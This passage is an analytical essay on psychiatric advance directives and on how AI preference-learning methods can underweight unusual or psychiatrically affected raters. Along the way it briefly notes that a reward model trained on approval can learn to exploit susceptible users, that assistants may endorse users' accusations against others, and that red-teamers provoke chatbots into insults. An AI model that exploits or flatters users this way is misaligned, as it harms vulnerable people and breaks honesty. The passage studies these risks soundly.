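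The CRIMSON researchers had evidence that some teams never fully carried out the plans. Staff had combined the planning meetings with routine reviews that paid little attention to what patients wanted. This may explain the result, but it also shows what can go wrong when an ordinary health service adopts the idea.

In a French trial by Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022), peer workers, who have their own experience of mental illness, helped patients write advance directives. The 394 participants had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or schizoaffective disorder and had been compulsorily admitted in the previous year. Over the next year, 27% of those offered this help were compulsorily admitted again, compared with 40% of the control group, a difference of about one person for every eight offered help.

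The law is unlikely to explain the difference, because French law gives psychiatric directives no specific force. The document may have helped staff respond earlier, or the conversations with a peer worker may have mattered more than the document. The trial can't separate the two effects, since the control group had no help from a peer worker and, in most cases, no directive. A fall in compulsory admissions also doesn't show that doctors followed the directives.

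### Whose voice a directive carries

Most people need help to write a directive. In an American trial published in 2006, 61% of patients offered a session with a trained helper completed a directive, compared with 3% of those who received only information. But the helper can also influence what the document says.

*Whose voice is heard?* (Quenum, 2026) examines this risk when the helper is a mental health professional, often a nurse. It focuses on women, whom staff may dismiss as emotional or exaggerating. The paper reviews theory and earlier research without adding new data, so it can show how the influence might work but not how common it is.

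Quenum uses an older classification of doctor–patient relationships to describe how a professional might help. A professional who only supplies facts leaves the patient to decide, which does little for someone who cannot yet make sense of the facts. Another might help a patient work out what matters most to her. If that is her job, they could look for a treatment that still lets her get up in the morning. A third might openly try to change the patient's mind. In Quenum's hypothetical example, a mother had a delusional encounter with the head of her children's school during an earlier episode, and the head reported her. She now wants to refuse both hospital and a drug that worked before. The professional asks about her reasons, explains the concerns about her health and tries to persuade her to reconsider.

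The nurse can persuade the mother respectfully, but the two are not equals, particularly inside the hospital. Quenum distinguishes knowing more about treatment from having the right to decide on it. If the mother accepts the drug because she is tired of arguing, the nurse's expertise has in effect replaced her right to decide. In the next crisis, staff would read her signature as proof that she had wanted the drug.

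Some professionals have the opposite worry, that patients will use directives to refuse all treatment. The research Quenum reviews gives little support for this. Patients generally wrote clear and clinically useful instructions, often with reasons such as a bad reaction to a drug, and very few refused all psychiatric medication. When psychiatrists and psychiatric nurses wrote directives for themselves in one study, 30% refused antipsychotics and 46% refused electroconvulsive therapy. A patient who refuses one of these treatments may therefore be making the same choice her clinician would.

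Quenum recommends letting people choose who helps them and when, and allowing them to write the document alone. The first recommendation seems more important, because a patient who fears her nurse could ask a peer worker instead. But a peer worker who had a terrible time on lithium might steer her away from a drug that suits her. Recording her reasons in her own words would help a doctor who reads "no lithium" see whether she was describing a tremor or repeating somebody's advice.

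Quenum also wants hospitals to document and review every case in which staff depart from a directive. Those records would begin to show how often doctors follow a directive when the patient who wrote it is in crisis, which is the largest gap in the research.

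## How preference-learning algorithms give some people's feedback less weight

Training software can reduce the weight of someone's ratings without anyone having made a decision about that person, so there may be no one who can explain why, as doctors can when they depart from a patient's directive. Sometimes this happens because a developer has added a method for catching careless raters, and sometimes the standard formula has this effect on its own.

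### The rationality parameter

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a given difference in scores always produces the same split in choices. Many researchers add a number, b, for how closely a person's choices follow the scores:

P(a person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB)))

Researchers call b the rationality parameter. It sets how reliably the model expects a person to choose the higher-scoring answer. At b = 0, the model treats the choice as random. If the scores differ by 1, the model expects the person to choose the higher-scoring answer 73 times in 100 at b = 1, 95 times at b = 3, and only 52 or 53 times at b = 0.1. Developers usually use the same b for everyone, but they can give ratings they distrust a lower b, which reduces the weight of those ratings. If two answers currently have equal scores, a choice shifts the scores with a strength of 0.5 at b = 1, but only 0.05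 at b = 0.1.

Nobody can observe b. Suppose a man compares a cautious answer with a blunt one many times and picks the cautious one 60% of the time. He could be a steady judge with a slight preference for caution (b = 1 and a score difference of 0.405) or an erratic judge with a strong preference for it (b = 0.1 and a score difference of 4.05). Collecting more of his choices would not show which he is, because multiplying all his score differences by ten and dividing b by ten leaves every prediction unchanged.

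Developers can estimate his b by comparing him with other raters, but only if they assume that everyone has the same scores. If the others pick the cautious answer 73% of the time, the shared difference in scores is 1, and his 60% implies a b of about 0.4. But he may be as steady as they are and care less about caution. Software that assumes shared scores would record that difference in taste as unreliability.

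Researchers who study depression have the same difficulty. They often use a "temperature", the inverse of b, to describe how random a patient's choices are. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* points out that a higher temperature can cancel out a higher value, so the two are hard to separate in practice. Findings on whether depressed people choose more randomly are also mixed. *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* cites some studies in which they did, and a meta-analysis that found this difference with one method but not another.

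### Distorted reasoning or different values

A lower b allows for random error. People who say that illness distorts ratings usually mean something more specific, such as mania pushing choices towards risk. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choices alone cannot establish such an effect either.

They divide whatever produces a person's behaviour into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias. They then imagine an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even this observer could credit the person with any reward function at all, because some planner will always connect it to the behaviour. Ruth's choice of the transfer guide in September fits all of these explanations:

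- She values the chance of a fortune above security, and she reasons well.
- She values security, and mania has distorted her reasoning.
- She hates everything she chooses, and reliably picks whatever she likes least.

Nobody would believe the last explanation, but preferring the simplest one does not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, absurd explanations are among the simplest. "She wants whatever she does" needs a program hardly longer than one that describes what she does, whereas a realistic account has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Reversing both the wants and the reasoning adds almost nothing to the program's length, so every sensible explanation has an absurd counterpart that is about as simple. They argue that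 realistic accounts must be complex but do not prove it.

To choose between the explanations, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. They think this may be possible, because people constantly judge one another's irrationality and often agree, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions.

Rating data alone therefore cannot show that an illness distorts someone's ratings. A developer might find that people rate answers differently during manic episodes, but calling the difference a distortion assumes that the ratings they give when well are the right standard. That assumption is reasonable for Ruth, and she might well endorse it herself, but somebody should have to state and defend it.

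The result is equally a problem for the opposite view, that Ruth's September ratings show what she really wants, because that view also rests on an assumption her choices cannot support. Asking her helps, because she may mention a belief about the venture that someone can check. But if she says in October that she hadn't been herself, the developer still has to assume that she is a better judge now than she was in September.

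### Hidden context

Even if every rater reasoned perfectly, pooling their choices could still cause problems. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what mood they are in and how they understood the instructions.

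Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about sleeping badly, identical except that one ends with a crisis-line number. Ninety per cent of the raters choose the answer with the crisis line 70% of the time. The other 10% have seen crisis lines in too many answers and choose it only 5% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 5% = 63.5%, so the reward model learns to score the answer with the crisis line 0.55 higher. Training then pushes the assistant towards adding the crisis line for everybody.

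If the two groups were the same size, the pooled rate would be 37.5% and the difference would be 0.51 in the other direction, although nobody had changed their mind. The developer can produce the same change by weighting the groups:

| Weight given to the 10% | Pooled rate for the number | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | +0.85 |
| Half of normal | 66.6% | +0.69 |
| Normal | 63.5% | +0.55 |
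| Equal to the other 90% combined | 37.5% | −0.51 |

With normal weights, the reward model would favour the number until the group that dislikes it made up about 31% of raters. Giving the two groups equal influence would mean counting each member of the smaller group nine times as heavily as each member of the larger one, and being outnumbered is not enough to justify that.

When people choose between only two answers, preference learning gives the higher score to the one chosen more often. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks more than two answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of the choices against each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often.

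This rule can give one answer the highest score even when most raters prefer another. Suppose 55% of raters rank a plain answer first, an answer with a crisis-line number second, and a refusal that offers only the number third. The other 45% rank the answer with the number first, the refusal second, and the plain answer third. The plain answer wins 55% of comparisons against each alternative, so its average is 55%. The answer with the number wins 45% against the plain answer and 100% against the refusal, so it scores highest, with an average of 72.5%.

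People who favor the plain answer could reverse this by pretending to prefer the refusal to the answer with the number, which would lower the numbered answer's average to 45%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this.

Comparisons also leave out how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on their choices would remove this information, which would be slightly more convenient for most users but would seriously harm those who need it.

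The crisis-line number could work the same way. If 90 people each gain one unit of benefit from seeing it and 10 people each lose 20 units, it does more harm than good, but if those 10 lose only one unit each, it does more good than harm. People would make the same choices in both cases, so no algorithm that learns only from choices could tell the cases apart. The people with the most at stake may also be among the 90, since the number might save one of their lives. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that a system that followed the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

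### Weighting raters by agreement

Developers often have several people judge the same pair of answers, but many training methods treat a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating how reliable each rater is. The method assumes that every comparison has a true preference that nobody observes directly. It estimates the true preferences from the votes, scores each rater by how well their votes match those estimates, uses the scores to improve the estimates, and repeats until the results stop changing. It then gives less weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters disagree, and excludes any it classes as ties.

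The method dropped many comparisons as ties, whose share rose from 12% under simple voting to 29% in one dataset and 32% in another. It kept the remaining comparisons but gave them less weight the more raters disagreed. With five equally reliable raters and the method's scaling constant set to 1, a 3–2 vote gets a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous vote 0.88. Most models trained this way did better on standard benchmarks. For example, one model's win rate on a set of difficult questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

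Raters who dislike the crisis-line number could lose influence on unrelated subjects. Suppose a fifth of all comparisons involve the number, the software treats the majority's choice as correct, and all raters match the software's inferred answers 80% of the time on everything else. Overall, raters in the majority would match those answers 78% of the time, and raters who dislike the number only 65%. The method would then tend to give the second group less weight on recipes, even though they judge recipes as well as the majority does.

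Huang and colleagues say that the true preference is a statistical estimate, not meant to force a single correct answer, but the calculation still counts departures from it as errors. This is sensible when raters are checking which answer gives the right dose of a drug, and it would also catch people who click at random, but it is not sensible when people want different things. Huang and colleagues list the size of their models and the shortage of suitable data as limitations, but do not discuss the effect on raters with minority views.

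Other researchers have made this objection to majority voting in general. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how people label data for AI, argues that developers silence minority perspectives when they treat disagreement as noise. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) gives the example of coded language that only members of the targeted group may recognise. If only one of five raters recognises it as an insult, that rater is right but has the lowest agreement with the others.

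### Adjusting for suspected bias

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes changing b for each choice separately. An AI model estimates the probability, D, that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the software sets

b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is the level of suspicion at which the discount becomes substantial and k controls how sharply it takes effect. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a b of 0.95, while one with an 80% probability gets 0.05.

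The researchers tested this on questions designed to produce well-known mistakes, such as believing that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails. The simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. In the larger of two tests, a model trained with an ordinary fixed b answered correctly 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for a model trained with the adjustable b. The same model without either kind of training answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

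This result is impressive, and the method has an advantage over screening people because it evaluates each choice. A rater who avoids the mistake keeps full weight, even on a question that most people get wrong, and a developer would not need to know anyone's diagnosis. The method might seem to answer Tahseen's worry about unchecked approval if the AI model looked for signs of mania or delusion instead of the gambler's fallacy.

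That extension would be much less secure. The researchers could treat one answer to each test question as correct, which isn't possible for the question of whether to include a crisis-line number. In the larger test, the AI judge also tended to misidentify which answer was biased for some kinds of bias, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each kind to find and reverse these errors. Nobody has an equivalent set of ratings known to be distorted by illness, and building one would require the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

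The researchers raise the worry about paternalism themselves, and respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That is a fair defence for choices about coin tosses, but it would not justify a developer reinterpreting Ruth's preference for blunt answers.

### Removing inconsistent raters

A cruder approach is to remove raters whose answers vary too much. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of this on data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI model was, from 0 to 100. They compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with the variation across random selections of that rater's answers. Raters counted as consistent if their scores varied relatively little within themes.

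The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so filtering out the others raises the average harm rating. But Ghafouri and colleagues' figure of 18.6% for reversed majority verdicts may overstate the filter's effect. In the five-rater panels simulated in their appendix, 17 of 150 verdicts (about 11%) changed when only consistent raters took part, and 11 changed when only inconsistent raters did. The 18.6% figure may include both sets of changes, which total 28 of 150, or 18.7%.

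The measure also makes raters who draw fine distinctions look inconsistent, because the requests within a theme are not equally harmful. This matters for people with lived experience. A woman who used to self-harm might rate a question about supporting a friend 5 and a request for methods 95, and she would pass less easily than someone who gives about 85 to anything that mentions self-harm. This could explain part of the 13-point difference.

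A separate test in the same paper shows how a rater's expertise might be mistaken for confusion. Raters judged the harmfulness of two questions about household objects that people use to injure themselves. One version said that the person wanted to avoid the risks. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find that version less harmful, but 11% clearly rated it as more harmful. They interpret such reversals as a sign that the rater had no real opinion. But a rater who had once searched for this information might suspect that the person added the reassurance to get an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some reversals may reflect values they don't understand.

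Inconsistent ratings are also common. The typical rater in the PluriHarms data gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than a third of pairs of similar requests. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. If inconsistency were reason enough to discount people's ratings, developers would have to discount most raters.

### Who is likely to lose weight

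All three methods could give less weight to feedback from people whose views are unusual or fluctuate, but this is mostly inference, since none of the three papers reports how its method affects people with psychiatric diagnoses. Agreement weighting would discount unusual views, and a consistency filter might discount someone whose ratings changed with a psychiatric episode. A bias detector would discount whatever its AI judge had learned to classify as irrational. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency. This is mildly reassuring, but the traits that Li and colleagues describe measuring include values, moral views and empathy, not psychiatric history.

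Evidence from outside AI training makes the concern more plausible. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compared 33 people who failed attention checks with 919 who met every inclusion criterion. The two groups differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including those for anxiety, ADHD, autism and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Part of this difference may be spurious, since people who answer attention checks carelessly may also answer symptom questionnaires carelessly.

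*Predicting individual food valuation via vision-language embedding model* found that people with high psychiatric symptom scores were less predictable than others in how much they liked foods, but their ratings of how tasty or healthy the foods were were just as predictable. If something similar holds for ratings of AI answers, a developer who judged these raters by their likes and dislikes would underestimate how well they judge matters of fact.

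### Keeping disagreement in the data

Some hidden context can be included in the reward model's input. If the input includes Ruth's March request to leave out the crisis-line number, the model can learn that the answer without the number is better for people who have asked for that. It no longer has to learn a single ranking for everyone from the raters' choices, and nobody needs to know why Ruth asked.

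Developers can also record the percentage of raters who prefer each answer instead of only the winner. If they sort the raters in the crisis-line example into random panels of five and record only each panel's majority choice, the answer with the crisis-line number wins about 74% of the time instead of 63.5%, and the score difference almost doubles, from 0.55 to 1.05. Coyne recommends using percentages when raters are there to represent what a community thinks, because the developer then wants to measure the spread of opinion.

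Siththaranjan and colleagues go further and have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that hidden context is affecting the ratings. They tested this on data in which some raters had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, without labeling which was which. In the model's estimates, hidden context accounted for far more of the variation in the combined data than in either part alone.

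A developer can then choose answers by the low end of the range. When Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, the share of cases in which the harmful answer scored higher fell from 25% to 13%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

In the crisis-line example, this could remove the number from ordinary answers, because a tenth of raters strongly reject it and the rest like it only moderately. But it would also count against a frank answer about hearing voices if a tenth of raters found it alarming. The range doesn't show who objects or why. If 60% of choices favour an answer, there may be 60 people who always choose it and 40 who never do, or 100 people who each choose it about 60% of the time. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated choices from the same people.

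Separate reward models can use that information. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes earlier research in which models of individual raters recovered minority views that voting had lost. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by their patterns of agreement, which takes less computing than modelling each person. A group that rejected the crisis-line number would probably include people with and without a diagnosis, and nobody would have to disclose one. But if a tenth of raters belong to this group, 59% of random panels of five will include none of them, compared with 12% of panels of 20. *Are we chasing ghosts?* reports that researchers typically need no more than 20 raters to attribute a disagreement to particular groups. A panel of 20 still won't help if the developer never recruited the people concerned.

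Some methods of including minorities would not help people who find assistants overcautious. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some content unsafe that the majority had called safe, and it suggests adding these groups' rules to the majority's. These rules can only make content count as less safe, so they could not represent a group that considered a conversation about self-harm safe when the majority did not.

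Developers can check whether any of these remedies work by measuring how well a reward model predicts each rater's choices. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues, 2024) adapts measures of income inequality for this purpose. A single model that always predicted the answer with the crisis-line number would be wrong about 30% of the majority's choices and 95% of the minority's. The average error, 36.5%, would not reveal this disparity. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, would be only 0.16 and so would understate it somewhat. The largest gap between two raters' error rates, 65 percentage points, would show it clearly. Separate models for the two groups would reduce the minority's error to 5% and leave the majority's at 30%.

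A developer can use large errors to identify whose ratings to examine, but a large error does not prove that anyone has suffered an injustice, because people who click at random are also hard to predict. Gowaikar and colleagues point out that several widely used preference datasets do not identify which rater made each choice, so outsiders cannot calculate these measures.

Giving each user a personal reward model would keep users from being outnumbered, but it would bring back the problem with Ruth's September feedback. A model trained on her latest clicks would soon learn that she liked transfer guides, and a model trained on approval can learn to exploit susceptible users. The developer could instead use her ratings from the whole year. September would then count for little because it was only one month in twelve, which is a poor reason to discount it if that was when she finally found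 the courage to leave her job.

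## Rating studies: clinicians, crowd workers and people with lived experience

No weighting method can help people whose ratings nobody collected. A developer building an assistant for conversations about mental health could ask clinicians, crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) or people who have been ill themselves what a good answer is. The developer could also have a language model guess what any of these groups would say, and several recent projects have relied heavily on such guesses.

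### Real patients' priorities, simulated patients' ratings

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey of 335 people who had had a mental disorder in the past two years. Some were students, and the rest came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The survey asked how much they valued empathy, active listening, trust, respect for their autonomy, and support for changes they wanted to make themselves. Empathy came first for 62.7% of them, but they valued all five qualities almost equally on average, with mean importance ratings between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5.

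The researchers added safety, which was not on the list, as a requirement that no preference could outweigh. This is defensible, but it means nobody knows how the 335 people would have balanced safety against empathy, or what they would have counted as safe. For example, someone who once called a helpline and was then taken to hospital by the police might not find a referral to one reassuring.

After the survey, the researchers created written profiles, or personas, of 150 participants, listing each person's diagnoses, attitudes to AI and importance ratings. For each of 2,379 Reddit posts by people seeking support, OpenAI's GPT-5 played 50 different personas and ranked five possible answers as each one. The researchers used the pooled rankings to train a small open model. GPT-5 also judged the results, playing 50 personas that had not been used in training. The participants' priorities therefore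 influenced the training, but none of them rated the answers. Even if a profile recorded that a man gave autonomy 4.5 out of 5, GPT-5 had to guess whether he would find "Have you talked to your wife about this?" respectful or pushy.

The researchers compared seven models. The one trained for empathy alone won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy but only 47.8% on safety, while a version trained for both won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. These percentages are shares of comparisons won, not shares of answers that were safe. The empathy-only model still ranked above the original, untrained model on safety, which won 46.8% of its comparisons. Training only for the quality that most patients put first therefore gave up a possible gain in safety but did not make the model more dangerous than before. Adding more goals also reduced the gain in safety. A version trained on all five qualities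 plus safety won 52.3% of its safety comparisons, which was not a statistically significant difference from the original model.

Six licensed clinicians then compared this last version with the original on 100 posts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They usually preferred the trained version, but they agreed very little about which posts it had answered better. Kappa was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference, which is barely above chance. Kappa can understate agreement when raters usually favour one option. Even so, when Beikzadeh and colleagues left out ties and compared each clinician with the majority of the others, the clinician matched the majority 80% of the time on safety and only 65.5% on overall preference. If professionals differ this much, a developer can't treat a patient's rating as mistaken just because a clinician would disagree with it.

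GPT-5's simulated patients matched the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of the overall comparisons without ties, which the researchers take as a sign that the simulation is about as reliable as a clinician. But GPT-5 chose the trained model's answer in every one of those comparisons, and a rule of always choosing that answer would also score 70.3%. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 can identify the cases in which the trained model did worse. Agreement with clinicians also wouldn't show that the simulation reflects what patients want.

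### What lay raters miss

People in distress often want someone to agree with them, and raters may like answers that do. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary people notice when answers do this. It distinguishes between soothing, reframing (offering another way of seeing a situation) and endorsing (accepting the user's account of what caused it or who is to blame). Suppose a man writes that his colleagues deliberately left him out of a lunch. "That must have hurt" soothes him, "They may have thought you were busy" reframes the event, and "They obviously want you gone" endorses his reading of it.

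The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts three times each, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges rated both the friend and therapist answers as more soothing than the default answers. They also found that the friend answers endorsed more and reframed less than the default, while the therapist answers did the opposite.

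For 30 of the posts, 94 American adults from Prolific read the 90 answers, looked for each behaviour and rated how helpful the answers were. Two people with counselling training coded 60 of those answers. Both trained raters found endorsement in 30 instances, and the majority of lay raters caught 18 of these (60%). The lay raters found the three kinds of answer about equally helpful, giving the friend answers 2.87 out of 4, the therapist answers 2.78 and the default answers 2.73.

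This is a good reason not to rely on helpfulness ratings alone. An assistant could start agreeing more with its users' accusations against other people, and its ratings might hardly change. There is weaker evidence that endorsement is especially hard to detect. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%, a range that includes the 67% lay raters achieved for reframing. The trained raters also found endorsement difficult, with a kappa of 0.40 compared with 0.80 for soothing. But the 30 instances included only those on which the trained raters agreed, presumably among the clearest, so missing 12 was still a poor result for the lay raters.

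The study did not measure whether endorsement harms anyone. Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement can be appropriate when someone really has been treated unfairly. The raters had only the man's post, whereas he knows whether his colleagues have done this before.

It also can't show how people in distress would rate answers to their own problems, because the participants were judging support offered to strangers. The man at the centre of the dispute might be less likely to notice endorsement, since being agreed with is a relief, or he might spot at once that the assistant had accused his colleagues of something he never said they had done. The people who missed the endorsement were ordinary adults, not selected for distress or a diagnosis. If missing it were a reason to discount someone's ratings, developers would also have to discount those of the crowd workers they already use.

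Replacing crowd workers with professionals may make little difference if the rating form stays general. In Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, 150 Prolific users and 23 licensed therapists rated therapists' and chatbots' answers to real questions from a counselling website. Both groups found the chatbots' answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive. Yet 74% of participants said they would prefer a human therapist if they needed support, so a high score for an answer doesn't necessarily mean that people want that kind of help.

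### Therapists' principles and strangers' votes

PsyCoPref is a public dataset of more than 36,000 comparisons between answers to people seeking counselling. Therapists made very few of the judgements, although Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, describe the dataset as aligned with professional therapists' preferences. Experts in social work and psychiatry helped write seven principles, such as showing empathy, avoiding harmful language and promoting the client's autonomy. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored answers from a pool of 20 models from 1 to 5 on each principle. Two answers to the same person could go into the dataset as a pair if their average scores differed by at least 1.

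Two psychotherapists checked 200 pairs, about one in every 180. They agreed with each other on 87%, and with GPT-4o's choice on 92% and 85%. The therapists' agreement with each other was far higher than that among the six clinicians in the previous study, but the researchers had already removed pairs in which the two answers were close. The check shows that GPT-4o can usually tell a good answer from a clearly worse one, but not whose judgement to trust when two reasonable answers differ in tone or in how much they leave to the client.

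Averaging also gives avoiding harm only one-seventh of the total weight. An answer that scored 5 on six principles and 1 on avoiding harm would average 4.43 and beat an answer that scored 3 on everything. GPT-4o would probably mark a harmful answer down on other principles too, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Clients, who would be affected by the result, had no part in choosing the principles or their weights.

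In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) instead collected over 310,000 pairs of posts and comments from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people in crisis seek support from their peers. They scored each comment by its upvotes minus its downvotes and trained a small model to prefer high-scoring comments. Training on these votes comes closer to learning from people with lived experience than training on a set of principles does, since some of the voters have presumably been suicidal themselves. But nobody knows how many, and Kim and colleagues warn that votes may reflect what feels good to bystanders instead of what helps the person in distress.

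The original poster sometimes replies to a comment. A reply such as "thank you, I'm going to call my brother" or "please stop telling me it gets better" is better evidence of whether the comment helped than its votes are. The researchers removed the original posters' comments from the data, which made sense because they wanted examples of people giving support, but they could have used these replies to check whether the votes were a good guide.

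They then trained the model further on ratings from Prolific participants. In the first round, these raters gave the forum's comments an average of 2.93 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 4.36 for the model's answers. The model may write better. A clumsy "I was there last year, message me" may also mean more to a suicidal person than a polished paragraph, and a stranger rating the two for empathy may have no way of knowing that.

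The project also included a tool that helps forum members improve their comments. To create training examples for it, the researchers told another AI model to rewrite comments without suggesting hotlines or other crisis resources. OpenAI, by contrast, trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis lines when they may be suicidal. Each approach may suit its setting, one a peer forum and the other a chatbot, but neither the researchers nor OpenAI describes asking people who have been suicidal which they would want.

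### How OpenAI used clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains who helped decide what ChatGPT should do when a user may be psychotic, manic, suicidal or too attached to the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians from OpenAI's network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of the model's answers or advised on the general approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in these conversations and had outside experts review its definitions.

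Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers about serious situations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The experts agreed with one another about an answer 71% to 77% of the time. If half the answers were undesirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and these figures would correspond to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

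In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. The model replies, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", and suggests ways to calm down. Clinicians have good reason to want this kind of reply, because agreeing with him could strengthen the delusion. But people who have held such beliefs would know more about whether someone in that state keeps reading after the first flat denial. OpenAI's automated tests can't settle that question, because the new model's 92% score on difficult conversations of this kind measures how well its answers follow the company's own guides.

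OpenAI mentions "user research" among its methods but does not describe anyone taking part because of lived experience. Some of the clinicians have probably been patients, but they took part as clinicians. The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which the company announced the same month, consists of researchers and other experts.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) follows the same pattern. ChatGPT can now carry short notes about signs of serious risk from one conversation into later ones. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create these notes and how long the model should use them. A user who mentions suicidal thoughts one night and asks about painkillers for back pain a week later has a stake in how long the note affects her answers, and OpenAI cannot learn from clinicians' advice how it feels to receive those answers.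 The company found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the notes. That average could easily hide strong objections from the few people the notes describe.

OpenAI's call for research grants on AI and mental health lists "synthesized views from people with lived experience" among the results that could inform the company's safety work. Using these views would be an improvement, but it would give people with lived experience less influence than the clinicians had. The clinicians wrote and rated answers themselves, whereas a researcher would choose which of the patients' views to pass on.

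### Excluding raters to protect them

Researchers have reason to be careful about whom they recruit. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes crowd workers who had to look at violent images or transcribe conversations about child trafficking. Workers often couldn't tell beforehand what a job would contain, and some had signed confidentiality agreements that prevented them from talking about it afterwards, even to get support. A day of rating answers about suicide methods could badly hurt someone who attempted suicide last month.

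A South Korean study shows how protective screening can work. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited people who are looked down on for attending universities outside Seoul. Participants did red-teaming, which means deliberately provoking a model into harmful behaviour to expose its weaknesses, by trying to get chatbots to insult people like themselves. Before the task, applicants completed a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. The researchers excluded seven who reported any sign of hyperarousal, which included disturbed sleep, and gave them information about counselling.

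Distress rose sharply among the 20 people who did the task, and their opinion of how others value their group fell, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 said the 45-minute session was too short, and participants described a sense of agency and of protecting others like them. Their experience also made them good at the work. One, a private tutor, based an attack on how he imagined wealthy parents talk about tutors from regional universities.

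The study could not show whether the seven would have fared worse, because they never did the task. Passing the questionnaire did not guarantee that someone would be all right. Among those who took part, people less satisfied with their university tended to become more distressed, which a questionnaire about trauma symptoms would not reveal.

None of this specifically concerned psychiatric patients, but if a developer applied the same rule to ratings of mental health answers, it would exclude a large share of the people who had recently been ill, because disturbed sleep is common in depression, mania and anxiety. Beikzadeh and colleagues required participants to have had a recent disorder. They could do this safely because a survey about what makes a good therapist is much less upsetting than an hour of insults.

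Excluding these people would also make the data worse. Díaz and colleagues treat lived experience as a form of expertise. They cite a project that labelled Twitter images to detect warning signs of violence among young people involved in gangs in Chicago. People with ties to the community labelled the images very differently from social work graduate students who had been trained for the task. Professional knowledge can also cause errors. In another study they cite, medical experts were more likely than other people to report that a text stated a medical fact when it did not, because they already knew the fact was true. A psychiatrist could similarly misread a post about hearing friendly voices as a cry for help.

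Exclusion can also cost people money. Díaz and colleagues note that many crowd workers do this work because health problems or disability keep them at home. If disclosing a diagnosis meant losing paid tasks, some would hide it, and the developer would have the same raters but be less able to protect them.

It would be fairer to match the protection to the task. Judging whether a recipe needs a crisis-line number is no more dangerous for Ruth in March than for anyone else, so barring raters with bipolar disorder from that task would not protect her. For upsetting tasks, a developer can show people examples first, let them stop without losing pay and arrange support, as the Korean researchers did. One of their participants stopped ten minutes early. Exclusion makes sense when someone's current symptoms make a particular task dangerous, but that person could still comment on the rating criteria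 or say what had helped them in a crisis.

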